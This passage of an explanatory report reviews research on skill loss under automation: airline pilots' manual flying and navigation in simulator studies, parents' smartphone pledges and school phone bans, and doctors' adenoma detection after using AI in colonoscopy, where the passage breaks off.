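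Sixteen volunteers who flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines took part in tests in a NASA simulator. They had nearly 18,000 flying hours on average. Each pilot flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach (the climb away after abandoning a landing). The experimenters counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed, more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or so far from the course that the deviation went off the scale that shows it.

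The pilots mostly steered well. During the arrival, they missed 4 of 48 speed targets with the autopilot on, 11 when they steered by the flight director's crossbars and 7 when they flew on raw data. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. They found the missed approach harder because it was busier, and missed 14 of 64 speed targets when flying it by hand. The few who strayed from the approach path noticed quickly and abandoned the landing.

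The same pilots did much worse without the flight management computer, which stores the route, tracks the aircraft's progress along it and draws a map. They had to navigate by radio beacons instead. Nearly all of them could still tune a beacon and fly to it, but most had lost the habit of checking what came next. Seven of the 16 misjudged the point where they should have abandoned the approach, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Four read a lower altitude from the chart, said it aloud and failed to descend to it. Only one pilot made no significant navigation error.

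Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that would have warned the crew:

| Faulty instrument | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Pilot's heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
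| All airspeed displays | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

All five pilots who did not look at the other altimeters strayed from their altitude. The airspeed failure, caused by blocked sensors, resembled the one on Air France 447. Nearly all the pilots eventually worked out what was wrong, but half set off the stall warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times. These pilots knew they were taking part in an experiment, so they were probably more prepared for trouble than a crew on a quiet night flight. None of the main studies measured how much surprise would add to the errors.

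Differences in practice may explain part of the gap between steering and navigating. Eleven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off, but none practised navigating by beacons alone. However, Mengelkoch's pilots had stopped flying altogether, and their thinking skills still faded more than their handling did, so the two parts of the skill probably do decay at different rates. Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for their own pilots, so they could not say how much skill any of them had lost.

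About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, they were thinking about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent on raw data. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more also made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, but with only 16 pilots, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Pilots who mentally follow the automation may keep their skills, as Casner and colleagues suggest, or some people may be less attentive both with and without it.

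### Recent practice counts for more than career hours

The largest of these experiments, *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), compared pilots who land often with pilots who rarely do. It tested 126 randomly selected pilots from one European airline. The airline's short-haul crews flew the Airbus A320, and its long-haul crews flew the larger A340. The averages below come from *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018), a second analysis of the same flights.

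| Group | Pilots | Total flying hours | Years since flight school | Landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 3,438 | 5.8 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 11,276 | 18.1 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 7,204 | 12.2 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 14,969 | 24.4 | 3.5 |

Each pilot flew a ten-minute approach to Munich in a simulator, with a gusty wind and cloud down to 270 feet. The autopilot and flight director had failed, so the pilots had to follow the runway's two radio beams, one for direction and one for height, by watching needles on a display. The researchers measured the aircraft's deviation from each beam in "dots", the divisions marked on that display.

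Between 1,000 and 270 feet, the most demanding part of the approach, short-haul pilots deviated by an average of about 0.15 dots and long-haul pilots by about 0.29, calculated from the figures in the second analysis. The long-haul average was about twice as large but still well under one dot. Whether a pilot flew short-haul or long-haul predicted the result better than any other factor the researchers examined. Long-haul first officers had twice the total hours of short-haul first officers and still flew less accurately.

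Because the two groups flew different aircraft, practice may not account for the whole gap. The A340 is less agile than the A320 and approaches at 154 knots rather than 137. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but Haslbeck and colleagues acknowledge that pilots may not be able to fly them in exactly the same way. They also found that long-haul pilots more often moved the stick in two directions at once, but said they could not separate the effect of practice from that of the aircraft.

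A British study avoided much of this problem by testing pilots in a single type of simulator, a Boeing 737. In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009), an examiner graded the pilots while the simulator recorded their flying. A significant proportion flew poorly. Pilots who had done more hand flying recently performed better, especially at holding the right speed, while long-term hand-flying experience made much less difference. Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues later published the work as *The relationship between manual handling performance and recent flying experience in air transport pilots* (2010). According to *The Manual Flight Skill of Modern Airline Pilots* (Puentes, 2011), the study tested 66 pilots, and "recent" meant the weeks just before the test.

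Ebbatson's result could partly reflect reverse causation, because pilots who fly well by hand may choose to do it more often. Some pilots in IATA's survey said that a lack of confidence discouraged them from flying by hand. This is less of a problem for the Airbus study, where the number of landings depended mainly on whether a pilot flew short or long routes. Both studies suggest that recent practice matters more for manual flying skill than career hours, and they have different weaknesses, so the conclusion is fairly convincing.

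A smaller American study found no such difference. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, reported how 30 airline pilots flew five manoeuvres on raw data without a briefing beforehand. There was no significant difference between the 18 who flew narrowbody aircraft, mostly on shorter routes, and the 12 who flew widebodies. But groups of that size could easily miss a real difference. For a four-in-five chance of detecting one at the usual 5 percent significance level, it would have to be about this large:

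2.8 × √(1/12 + 1/18) ≈ 1.04 standard deviations

Gillen's explanation is that the widebody pilots had more experience with older aircraft, while the narrowbody pilots got more practice at take-offs and landings. If so, past experience with older aircraft still helps pilots fly manually.

Both groups scored low. A check pilot graded each manoeuvre from 1 to 5, where 4 met the standard for an airline transport pilot, the highest US pilot certificate. A 3 meant small deviations that the pilot promptly corrected, and a 2 meant a major deviation lasting more than ten seconds. Average scores ranged from just under 2.4 for holding (circling in a set pattern while waiting to land) to 3.2 for take-off. Pilots seldom if ever fly a holding pattern on raw data, and much of the work is mental, so the low holding score fits what Casner and colleagues found.

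Before the test, every pilot agreed at least somewhat that they could fly all of these manoeuvres except the hold, which the question left out. About four in five said they often practised basic instrument flying. Many were evidently overconfident. The study shows that the pilots fell short of a standard, but it doesn't show how far they had declined, because Gillen had no earlier scores and no comparison group with plenty of raw-data practice.

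### Can pilots regain 75 percent in five minutes?

The aviation safety group RASG-PA gave airlines an encouraging figure in 2024. It told them that skill in manual flight returns quickly with practice, by up to 75 percent in as little as five minutes, and credited this finding to Puentes. But Puentes did not retrain anyone. The research was a master's thesis that compared voluntary incident reports from pilots of older and newer cockpits, and it found no significant difference in how often they reported unstable approaches. (Pilots decide which incidents to report, so this is weak evidence that their skills were equal.)

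The thesis's literature review attributes the 75 percent figure to a 1958 study by Ammons and colleagues. They trained people for up to eight hours on a simulated flight task, then left them without practice for between a day and two years. Longer breaks led to greater losses, but practice soon restored much of the skill. In *Degradation of Learned Skills*, a 1972 review for NASA, Gardlin and Sitterley included the study among early experiments whose arbitrary sequences of actions did not represent real operational tasks.

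The study is good evidence of savings in relearning, but it does not show that airline pilots can regain in five minutes most of what they need to fly a jet. "Up to 75 percent" describes the best result, and the thesis does not make clear what it is a percentage of. If someone scored 100 after training and 40 after a long break, returning to 75 percent of the old score would bring them to 75, while regaining 75 percent of the lost points would bring them to 85.

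Even if the figure applied to pilots, five minutes would often be too long. On Air France 447, the recording ended 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. Gardlin and Sitterley also report that a warm-up helps after a break, but a pilot cannot warm up before an unexpected failure.

The evidence on how quickly pilots lose skills is slightly better. Besides Mengelkoch's four-month experiment, Puentes cites a 1983 study in which private pilots lost proficiency in important manoeuvres, including emergency ones, in as little as eight months without continued practice. Neither study gives a rate for airline pilots, who fly every week and may steer by hand for a few minutes on each flight. They might lose their handling skills more slowly, but an ordinary automated flight gives them hardly any practice at navigating without the computer.

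### What to practise, and where

These results help explain why the FAA discouraged quotas for hand flying. The advice came from an industry committee, which told the FAA in *Recommendation 16-9* (2016) that it knew of no evidence to support any particular number of hours. Ebbatson and the Airbus researchers showed that recent practice matters, but they did not show how much is enough.

Casner and colleagues think that following the crossbars probably does not keep a pilot's instrument scanning sharp, so they recommend some practice on raw data. They put more weight on frequently practising navigation and failure diagnosis. Pilots could do some of this on computer-based simulators, which do not need to reproduce the feel of an aircraft. They could also practise mentally on ordinary flights, by estimating when to begin the descent or checking the next turn against a chart before the computer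 makes it. This mental practice is free, but Casner and colleagues doubt how well people can pay attention to a system that seldom fails.

The FAA's advisory committee says a simpler training device can be suitable for some flight-handling practice, but it recommends a full flight simulator for crosswind landings and for recovering as an aircraft nears a stall.

Even with the right equipment, the usual simulator sessions may not be enough. Ebbatson tested pilots immediately after their annual proficiency check, and many still flew poorly. In Casner's study, seven pilots had at least sometimes dealt with puzzling instrument readings in recurrent training, but they handled the three failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers only a few familiar failures. When Puentes was writing, captains typically had to demonstrate stall recovery every six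 months and first officers once a year. Sessions that infrequent can teach or test a manoeuvre, but for most of the year they hardly count as recent practice.

None of these studies randomly assigned some pilots to extra simulator time and others to extra hand flying on ordinary flights, so they cannot show which works better. The main argument for ordinary flights is frequency, since each landing is a chance to practise. Short-haul pilots make about 16 landings a month, while long-haul pilots make two or three. Haslbeck and Hoermann therefore suggest letting long-haul crews fly some short routes, or move between the two kinds of flying more often. This would give them more practice even if their airline kept the autopilot on for most of every flight.

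Instructors could also make better use of the time they have. In *Stirring the Pot*, pilots who mostly moved the stick in one direction at a time tended to fly more accurately, though most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Haslbeck and colleagues suggest showing trainees a record of their own stick movements so they can see when they overcorrect.

### Practising with passengers aboard

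The strongest reason to leave the autopilot on is that automated airliners have a good safety record. RASG-PA calls it "undeniable" that new cockpit technology has reduced fatal accidents, citing Airbus figures that compare successive generations of jets. Newer jets also have better engines, warning systems and pilot training, so the reduction is not all due to the autopilot.

Practice can also cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent. Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 returning to East Midlands airport in England, whose crew chose to fly the approach by hand because the weather was fairly good. They disconnected the autopilot and autothrust but forgot to select the flight director's approach mode, so it did not prompt them to descend. When they noticed they were too high, they turned the flight director off and continued on raw data. The pilot could not hold a steady path and let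 the speed drop too far. The aircraft landed heavily with its nose high, and its tail struck the runway, causing substantial damage. Investigators found nothing wrong with the aircraft and named the pilot's inadequate manual flying as a significant factor.

Accident lists can make poor hand flying look more common than it is. Werfelman (2017), in *Maintaining Manual Skills*, includes a helicopter that hit an unlit crane in London. She apparently chose it because the pilot was flying manually, but the investigators she cites blamed the pilot's decision to turn towards the crane and failure to see it in time. The East Midlands accident is a much clearer example of poor hand flying. Using the autopilot would probably have prevented the damage, but it would have left the pilot no better prepared for an autopilot failure.

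Haslbeck and colleagues make a similar reply to airlines that restrict hand flying. Such an airline would depend more and more on automation that never fails, which it cannot assume. How strong this reply is depends on how often pilots need the skill and how much risk the practice adds. Gillen reports that one airline in the study had two failures in ten years that could have forced pilots to rely on raw data, and both crews landed safely. Suppose that airline made 5 million flights in the decade, its pilots practised on one flight in ten, and the practice cut the chance of a crash after such a failure by 10 percentage points:

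crashes prevented = 2 × 0.10 = 0.2

practice flights = 5,000,000 ÷ 10 = 500,000

break-even risk = 0.2 ÷ 500,000 = 1 crash in 2.5 million practice flights

If practice caused crashes more often than that, it would do more harm than good. Apart from the two failures, these numbers are only illustrative. The calculation also leaves out cases like Asiana 214, where the aircraft had not failed but the pilots needed better flying skills. Counting such cases would strengthen the argument for practice, perhaps by a lot.

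The FAA's advisory committee wanted each airline to formally assess the risks before writing its policy. Good conditions do not remove the risk, as the A321 crew found, but a pilot who is practising can usually stop. The pilots in Casner's study who drifted off the approach path climbed away at once, whereas the A321 crew continued an unstable approach to the runway.

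## Smartphones: parents' pledges, school bans and what changed when phones were removed

Navy navigators and airline pilots practise an old skill but keep the machine that replaced it. Campaigners against children's smartphones want to take the phones away, or at least delay them, and they teach little in their place. Parents decide for their own children and legislators for whole states, so most of the people who chose these restrictions do not have to do without a phone themselves.

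### From private worry to pledges and laws

The American campaign Wait Until 8th asks parents to pledge not to give their child a smartphone until eighth grade, at about age 13. It was already recruiting in 2017 and now has more than 130,000 pledges. It can spread quickly once a town takes it up. In Wilmette, Illinois, the number of participating families grew from about 100 to 550 in a year, according to The Record North Shore's *Wait Until 8th pledge has surged among local parents*.

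The British campaign began in February 2024 with an Instagram post by Daisy Greenwell, whose eight-year-old daughter's classmates were starting to get smartphones. Greenwell wrote that she wanted to hold out and looked for other parents who would wait with her. The WhatsApp group she set up with Clare Fernyhough reached its limit of 1,023 members within 24 hours (Veramendi, 2026, *Smartphones and children's mental health*). That September the campaign, by then called Smartphone Free Childhood, launched a "Parent Pact" in which parents promise no smartphone before 14 and no social media before 16. The campaign announced in *Celebrating 100,000 Parent Pacts (with a few famous parents)* that the pact had 100,000 signatures after six months.

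By early 2026 more than 165,000 parents at over 15,600 British schools had signed the pledge, only about 11 per school. Among England's state primary schools, Veramendi found 329 where at least 20% of families had signed by June 2026, and roughly 12,000 where fewer than 5% had. Schools reached high coverage when a motivated parent led the effort, but campaigns could stall if that parent seemed to be judging the others.

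Both campaigns suggest a basic phone, for calls and texts, to families who want to stay in touch with a child. Smartphone Free Childhood publishes a list of suitable models. British internet searches for a "safe phone" for children began rising sharply about a year before Greenwell's post, so some parents were already looking for a substitute. The searches don't show how many parents bought one, and the pledge counts don't record what phone, if any, a child carries instead.

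Parents could point to alarming figures. Health service figures for England that Veramendi cites show that 12.5 percent of children aged 8 to 16 probably had a mental disorder in 2017, and that by 2023 the share had grown to 20.3 percent. In the United States, the rate of adolescent depression rose from 8.1 percent in 2009 to 15.9 percent in 2019. Neither trend shows that phones were the cause. The best-known book to blame them, Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation*, came out in March 2024, a few weeks after Greenwell's post. It probably did more to spread the movement than to start it, although Haidt had already made the case in articles. The death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who took her own life in 2017, had shaped the related British argument about social media. In 2022 a London coroner found that online content had contributed to her death.

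Schools had a more everyday reason to restrict phones. In a 2024 survey, 72 percent of American high school teachers called phone distraction a major problem in their classrooms (cited in Figlio and Özek, 2025, *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes*). Florida passed the first statewide ban in May 2023, before the British campaign existed. It covered only lesson time, but a 2025 law extended it to the whole day in elementary and middle schools. By November 2026, at least 40 states and the District of Columbia banned or restricted phones during the school day (Barshay, 2026, *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains*). Figlio and Özek (2026) count almost two dozen states with all-day bans. About a quarter of countries had a national law or policy against phones in schools in 2023, and more than half had legislated limits by 2026.

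Governments have also begun to set minimum ages for social media. Australia's limit of 16 took effect in December 2025, and Britain announced its own in June 2026, which it plans to enforce from 2027. France's National Assembly approved a limit of 15 in January 2026. These limits apply to accounts, so a 12-year-old may still own a smartphone.

### Why no family wants to go first

A pilot can practise hand flying whether or not other pilots do, but a parent who withholds a smartphone may leave the child out of friendships that now depend on group chats. "No one wants to be the first person who says it," Courtney Moss, a Minnesota mother, told the local television station KARE 11 in 2017, although she believed the other parents felt the same way.

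A small example with made-up numbers shows how parents can get stuck. Each number is how well things turn out for one family:

| The family's choice | Every other child has a smartphone | No other child has one |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the child a smartphone | 5 | 8 |
| Withholds it | 2 | 10 |

The family does better to give in if every other child has a phone (5 versus 2), and to withhold one if no other child does (10 versus 8). All the families would prefer that no child had a phone, but none can bring that about alone, which economists call a coordination problem.

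Suppose the outcomes change evenly as phones spread, and let x be the share of other children who have one:

outcome without a phone = 10 − 8x

outcome with a phone = 8 − 3x

The two are equal when x is 0.4, so a family does better withholding the phone only if fewer than 40 percent of the other children have one.

A pledge that takes effect only after enough families have signed removes the risk of going first. A family that signs does better if enough others join, and if too few do, it gives its child a phone like everyone else and still gets 5. In a class of 21 children where 15 families sign, each signing family's child has 20 classmates, 6 of them with phones, so x is 0.3. Withholding a phone is then worth 7.6 and giving in is worth 7.1, so no family that signed has a reason to back out and the pledge needs no penalty.

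But the threshold has to be high enough to keep families from dropping out. If the pledge took effect with ten families, each of them would face 11 phones among the other 20 children. Withholding would then be worth 5.6 and giving in 6.35, so signatories would start to drop out. Wait Until 8th activates its pledge at ten families in a grade, which may be a small minority in a big school. Ten could still be enough if they include most of a child's close friends, since a child probably cares more about those friends than about the rest of the grade.

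Parents also learn from a pledge what other parents think. A Wilmette mother discovered "as soon as I started talking about it" that she was in the majority. In Fairfield, Connecticut, parents emailed each other ideas for some time without starting a pledge, until one of them, Keri, lost patience, signed and told everyone. She says in Wait Until 8th's *How can you rally other families to delay the smartphone with you?* that she thought the community had been "waiting for some people to go first". The British pact relies heavily on this effect. Its organisers told Veramendi that parents sign less to bind themselves than to show other families in the same school year what they think.

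At one junior school in St Albans, north of London, the share of final-year pupils (aged 10 and 11) with a smartphone fell from 75 to 12 percent within a year, and then to 3 percent. Nationally, 73 percent of children that age had one. St Albans was the first British city where primary headteachers jointly urged parents to delay giving children smartphones, so this is close to the best case. But it shows that families acting together can quickly make smartphones rare among their children.

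### What students would pay for everyone to quit

Parents' remarks are weak evidence of a trap, because it costs nothing to say that you wish phones did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, put money behind the question. They asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The researchers would later draw a random offer and make it only to students whose answers implied that they would accept, which gave students a reason to answer honestly. They then changed how many other people would leave. Their policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), gives the averages:

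| Who deactivates for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The user alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The user, while others at the university are asked to do so too | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participants at the university (users' answers) | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| All participants at the university (non-users' answers included) | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to leave the app on their own but would have paid $24 for everyone to leave together. A company or regulator that looked only at the first figure would conclude that students valued the app. The last row shows that people who never joined were also worse off because others used it.

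The result is clearer for TikTok, where about 60 percent of users would have paid something for a joint exit, than for Instagram, where 46 percent would have. But when asked directly, 57 percent of Instagram users and only 33 percent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the app. Bursztyn and colleagues report that the two measures were correlated across individual students, but the averages suggest that the size of the trap depends a good deal on how students are asked.

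The experiment concerned social media, not phones, and its participants were adults. It also included a maps app for comparison, and only 5 percent of students wished that app did not exist. This suggests that people feel trapped more by the social apps on a phone than by the phone itself. If so, a basic phone is a sensible compromise because it keeps calls and texts and removes the feeds, although its owner also loses the maps app.

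### Two weeks without mobile internet

Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health*, tested what happens when adults give up mobile internet on their own. They recruited 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada, with an average age of 32. An app blocked all internet access on the participants' phones for two weeks, but they could still call, text and go online on a computer. Half of them, chosen at random, started at once. The others served as a comparison group for two weeks and then did the same.

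Most participants did not manage it. Only 266 set up the block, and 119, about a quarter of those who had agreed, kept it on for at least 10 of the 14 days. The researchers still counted everyone who completed the surveys, whether or not they had complied. These are the results for the group that started at once:

| Measure | Before | After two weeks of blocking | Two weeks after the internet returned |
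|---|---|---|---|
| Daily screen time | 314 minutes | 161 minutes | 265 minutes |
| Well-being (1 to 7) | 4.65 | 5.05 | 4.89 |
| Mental health (1 to 7) | 4.58 | 5.22 | 5.08 |
| Sustained attention (task accuracy) | 2.75 | 2.91 | 2.85 |

The waiting group barely changed in the first two weeks, then improved by similar amounts during its own block. Two weeks after its internet access returned, when the experiment ended, the first group had kept about 60 percent of its gain in well-being and nearly 80 percent of its gain in mental health, but only a third of its cut in screen time.

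Castelo and colleagues report that 91 percent of participants improved on at least one of the three psychological measures. This is less impressive than it sounds, because people's scores go up and down anyway. In the waiting group, 47 percent improved on well-being, 52 percent on mental health and 46 percent on attention without any block. If those three changes were independent:

share improving on at least one = 1 − (0.53 × 0.48 × 0.54) ≈ 86 percent

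They are probably related, so the true figure for an untreated group would be somewhat lower. The difference between the group averages is much better evidence than the 91 percent.

The researchers also compare the effect on depression symptoms with that of antidepressants and find theirs larger. The comparison is skewed in the phone block's favor, because drug trials measure the improvement over a placebo, while this figure is the change from before to after in people who knew what the study was about. Most of them had also wanted to use their phones less. The attention effect was the smallest of the three, but it is more trustworthy because it came from a computer task in which people had to press a key for pictures of cities but not for mountains.

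The participants gave up mobile internet while their friends kept it, and on average they felt better. Those who most feared missing out at the start gained the most. This doesn't fit well with the idea of a trap in which leaving alone is the worst choice. Calls, texts and a laptop may have kept them in touch. Or people may overestimate how much they will miss, in which case the $55 that students wanted for leaving TikTok reflects their fear of missing out more than what they would actually lose. A child whose classmates arrange everything in a group chat may have more to lose than a 32-year-old.

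Cutting down on smartphone use may have more lasting benefits than stopping. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German trial that randomly assigned people to give up their smartphones for a week, use them an hour less each day, or carry on as usual. Both changes increased life satisfaction and reduced depression and anxiety. Four months later, the benefits were larger and more stable among those who had only cut down. However, participants estimated their own phone use, and such estimates are unreliable.

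### Phones locked away at school

A school ban gets round the coordination problem by removing every child's phone at once, but only until the end of the school day. In *School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing, phone use*, Goodyear, Randhawa and colleagues (2025) compared 20 English secondary schools that prohibited recreational phone use with 10 that allowed it. They surveyed 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15. Pupils in the schools that prohibited it spent about 40 minutes less on their phones during school hours, but the researchers found no evidence that these pupils used their phones less over the whole day or at weekends.

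They did not find a difference in mental well-being either. On a scale from 14 to 70, pupils at strict schools scored 0.48 points lower, with a plausible range from 2.05 lower to 1.06 higher. The researchers had decided beforehand that a difference of 3 points would matter, so the results make a worthwhile benefit unlikely. However, the study compared schools at a single period instead of following them through a change of policy, so other differences between the schools could have hidden an effect. In 16 of the 20 strict schools, pupils also kept their phones in their bags, within reach. Pupils who spent more time on their phones had worse well-being, but Weiss and Bonell (2025), in *Smartphone use and mental health*, caution that there is little causal evidence that cutting phone time helps.

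The best evidence on grades comes from India, where Alp Sungu, Pradeep Kumar Choudhury and Andreas Bjerre-Nielsen ran a semester-long trial with nearly 17,000 students at 10 colleges. They randomly chose which groups of students had to put their phones in a box at the start of each lecture. Grades in the phone-free groups rose by 0.07 standard deviations, according to Knowledge at Wharton (0.086 in an earlier version of the paper), enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Weaker students gained roughly twice as much, while science and engineering students gained little.

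The Indian students' well-being did not change, and they became slightly more afraid of missing out. Observers who visited unannounced saw less disruption and chatter. They also thought the students without phones looked more distracted, possibly because the students missed checking their phones, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A new RCT on banning smartphones in the classroom* (2025). The students did not report being more distracted. By the end, students who had been under the ban supported it more than those who had not.

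Teachers can also stop phones from distracting a class without taking them away. LSE's *We shouldn't ban smartphones in the classroom for older teens* (2025) reports research in which older teenagers learned most when teachers built phones into the lesson and told students what to use them for. This approach depends on teachers having good uses for phones, whereas collecting them in a box by the door works for any lecture.

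Figlio and Özek studied a Florida school district, one of the ten largest in the country, where students had to keep silenced phones in their bags all day. Every school had the ban, so they compared schools whose students had used phones heavily beforehand with schools where use had been light. In the first year, suspensions rose by 12 percent more in the heavy-use schools, and in-school suspensions of Black students by about 30 percent. Most of this increase had faded by the second year, though less so in middle and high schools. Test scores improved by 1.1 percentile points in the second spring. Students also skipped school less, which may explain nearly half of the test score gain in middle and high schools. The true effects were probably somewhat larger, because the light-use schools had the ban too.

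Two national studies in 2026 examined a stricter method, in which students lock their phones in a magnetic pouch on arrival and carry it until the end of the day. Allcott, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of School Phone Bans*, used sales records from Yondr, the main manufacturer, to compare schools that bought pouches with similar schools that did not. Teachers reported that the share of students using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61 to 13 percent. Suspensions rose by about 16 percent in the first year and then subsided. Students' well-being fell by 0.2 standard deviations at first, but by the second year after adoption it was 0.16 above where it would otherwise have been.

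The average effect on test scores over three years was close to zero, and Allcott and colleagues could rule out a gain of more than about 0.008 standard deviations. Scores rose slightly in high schools, mostly in mathematics, and fell by about half as much in middle schools. The researchers also found no improvement in attendance, online bullying or how well students said they paid attention in class.

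In November, *Phone-Free Schools and Achievement Growth* (Burland, Carminucci and colleagues, 2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion after tracking 3.3 million individual students at 4,600 schools. Strict bans with pouches raised growth in reading and mathematics by about 0.01 standard deviations a year, which the paper equates with one to two weeks of extra teaching. Fewer students had a very bad year in reading. Barshay points out that the exact figure was 0.0087 and that researchers usually regard even 0.1 as small. Thomas Kane, a co-author of the Harvard study, replied that a pouch costs about $25, while tutoring that achieves more can cost thousands of dollars per student.

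For a single year, a gain of 0.0087 is only just above the limit set by Allcott and colleagues, so the two studies barely disagree. But Burland and colleagues found that the faster growth continued after the first year. If these gains accumulate, students would be about 0.01 standard deviations ahead after one year, 0.02 after two and 0.03 after three. The average over the three years would be 0.02, more than twice the earlier study's limit. Burland and colleagues had each student's scores on the same test, which should make small changes easier to detect, while Allcott and colleagues had only school averages from different state tests. Few schools have used pouches long enough to resolve the disagreement.

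Older studies from other countries also disagree. Bans raised the scores of low-achieving pupils in England but had no measurable effect in Sweden. In Norwegian middle schools they left average results unchanged, although girls' grades rose and both sexes reported less bullying. On this evidence, a ban reliably reduces phone use in class and may help learning slightly. The first year is often difficult, and schools that judged the policy after two terms would count the suspensions but not any later effects.

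We can't learn much from these school studies about what lasts after a ban ends, because most of the schools kept theirs. In one sense the bans ended every afternoon, when pupils got their phones back, and the English pupils seem to have used them about as much as anyone else.

### What happened where parents waited

A pledge to delay the first phone applies at home as well as at school. Veramendi compared the 329 English primary schools where at least a fifth of families had signed the pact with similar schools where very few had. In the schools with more signatories, the number of pupils recorded as having social, emotional or mental health needs fell by about 8 percent relative to the comparison schools. Disability claims for children's psychiatric conditions fell by about 6 percent in those schools' neighbourhoods. Government officials decide those claims, so a change in how teachers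 label pupils cannot explain both results.

The pattern also looks roughly as one would expect if phones were responsible. The fall in claims was larger at ages 5 to 10 than among teenagers, most of whom already had a phone. Adult depression in the same areas did not change. However, the effect is surprisingly big. If only the children of families who signed had benefited, and a fifth had signed:

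reduction among those children = 8 ÷ 20 = 40 percent

Many of those children would not have had a smartphone yet anyway, since only about four in ten British children aged 8 or 9 have one. Families who did not sign may also have waited once the local norm shifted, which would spread the benefit over more children. Alternatively, the parents who organised the pact may have changed other things at the same time. Veramendi acknowledges this last possibility but thinks that, to explain the benefit, those changes would have to match the timing, the ages and the particular conditions affected. Veramendi's study is the most encouraging of any on these measures, but it covers only two years.

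### Attention and company

School bans and parents' pledges are organised decisions to restrict smartphones, but it is hard to say which skill anyone relearned. Navigators can check a star sight against their true position and examiners can grade a pilot's approach, but parents and teachers mostly hoped that children would pay attention and spend time with each other again.

Attention comes closest to a skill that people can lose and regain. When Castelo and colleagues blocked mobile internet, accuracy on the attention task rose, and they suggest that having fewer distractions let people practise concentrating. But phones may simply have been distracting people whose ability to concentrate had never faded. Relearning should produce a gradual improvement that lasts after the block ends, while removing a distraction should produce an immediate improvement that disappears as soon as the distraction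 returns. The researchers tested attention only before and after each fortnight, and people still used their phones less after the block ended, so the results fit either explanation.

People in the experiment spent more time socialising in person, exercising and being outdoors, and they felt more connected to others. The researchers did not measure whether anyone got better at talking to people. The fortnight offline may have given adults more chances to use social skills they already had.

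An eight-year-old has nothing to relearn yet, so parents who sign a pledge worry about something closer to never-skilling, where a child who always has a phone never learns to concentrate or make friends without one. They hope that extra years of ordinary childhood will teach those things without lessons. Florida's 2023 law does require lessons for older students, but these cover the harms of social media, such as addiction and misinformation. The pledges don't cover map reading, though phones have clearly displaced it.

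The British pact ends at 14, and most of the children it was designed for have not reached that age. Pupils who were in their last year of primary school when it launched will turn 14 between September 2027 and August 2028. Until then, no one can compare how they handle a first smartphone with how classmates who got one at 10 or 11 handle theirs.

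## AI assistance: measured skill loss and organised practice without AI

The best-known evidence that working with AI makes people worse at working without it is a fall in doctors' adenoma detection rate. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The detection rate is the share of these examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

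### Four Polish clinics before and after AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics. The doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average. In late 2021 the clinics joined a randomised trial of an AI system that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The system switched on automatically on some dates and off on others, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

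In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 percent). In the three months afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 examinations on days without AI (22.4 percent). The fall was 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study compared the clinics before and after they introduced AI, with no control group of clinics that continued without it. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and the new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. The researchers could adjust only for what the clinics had recorded, and the records gave no reason for the examination for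 more than a third of patients.

The clinics also had no data on how long doctors spent looking for growths as they withdrew the camera. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that this time can strongly affect detection. If busier doctors hurried, they would have found fewer adenomas without losing any skill.

The examinations with AI are another reason for doubt. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If the patients and the doctors' skill had stayed the same, the clinics should have seen something like this:

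expected rate with AI = 28.4 + 8.1 = 36.5 percent

actual rate with AI = 186 ÷ 734 = 25.3 percent

Detection was therefore lower than expected after the change whether the AI was on or off. A change in the patients would easily explain this. Deskilling could also explain it, if doctors had begun to search less carefully in every examination and the AI did not fully make up for it. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

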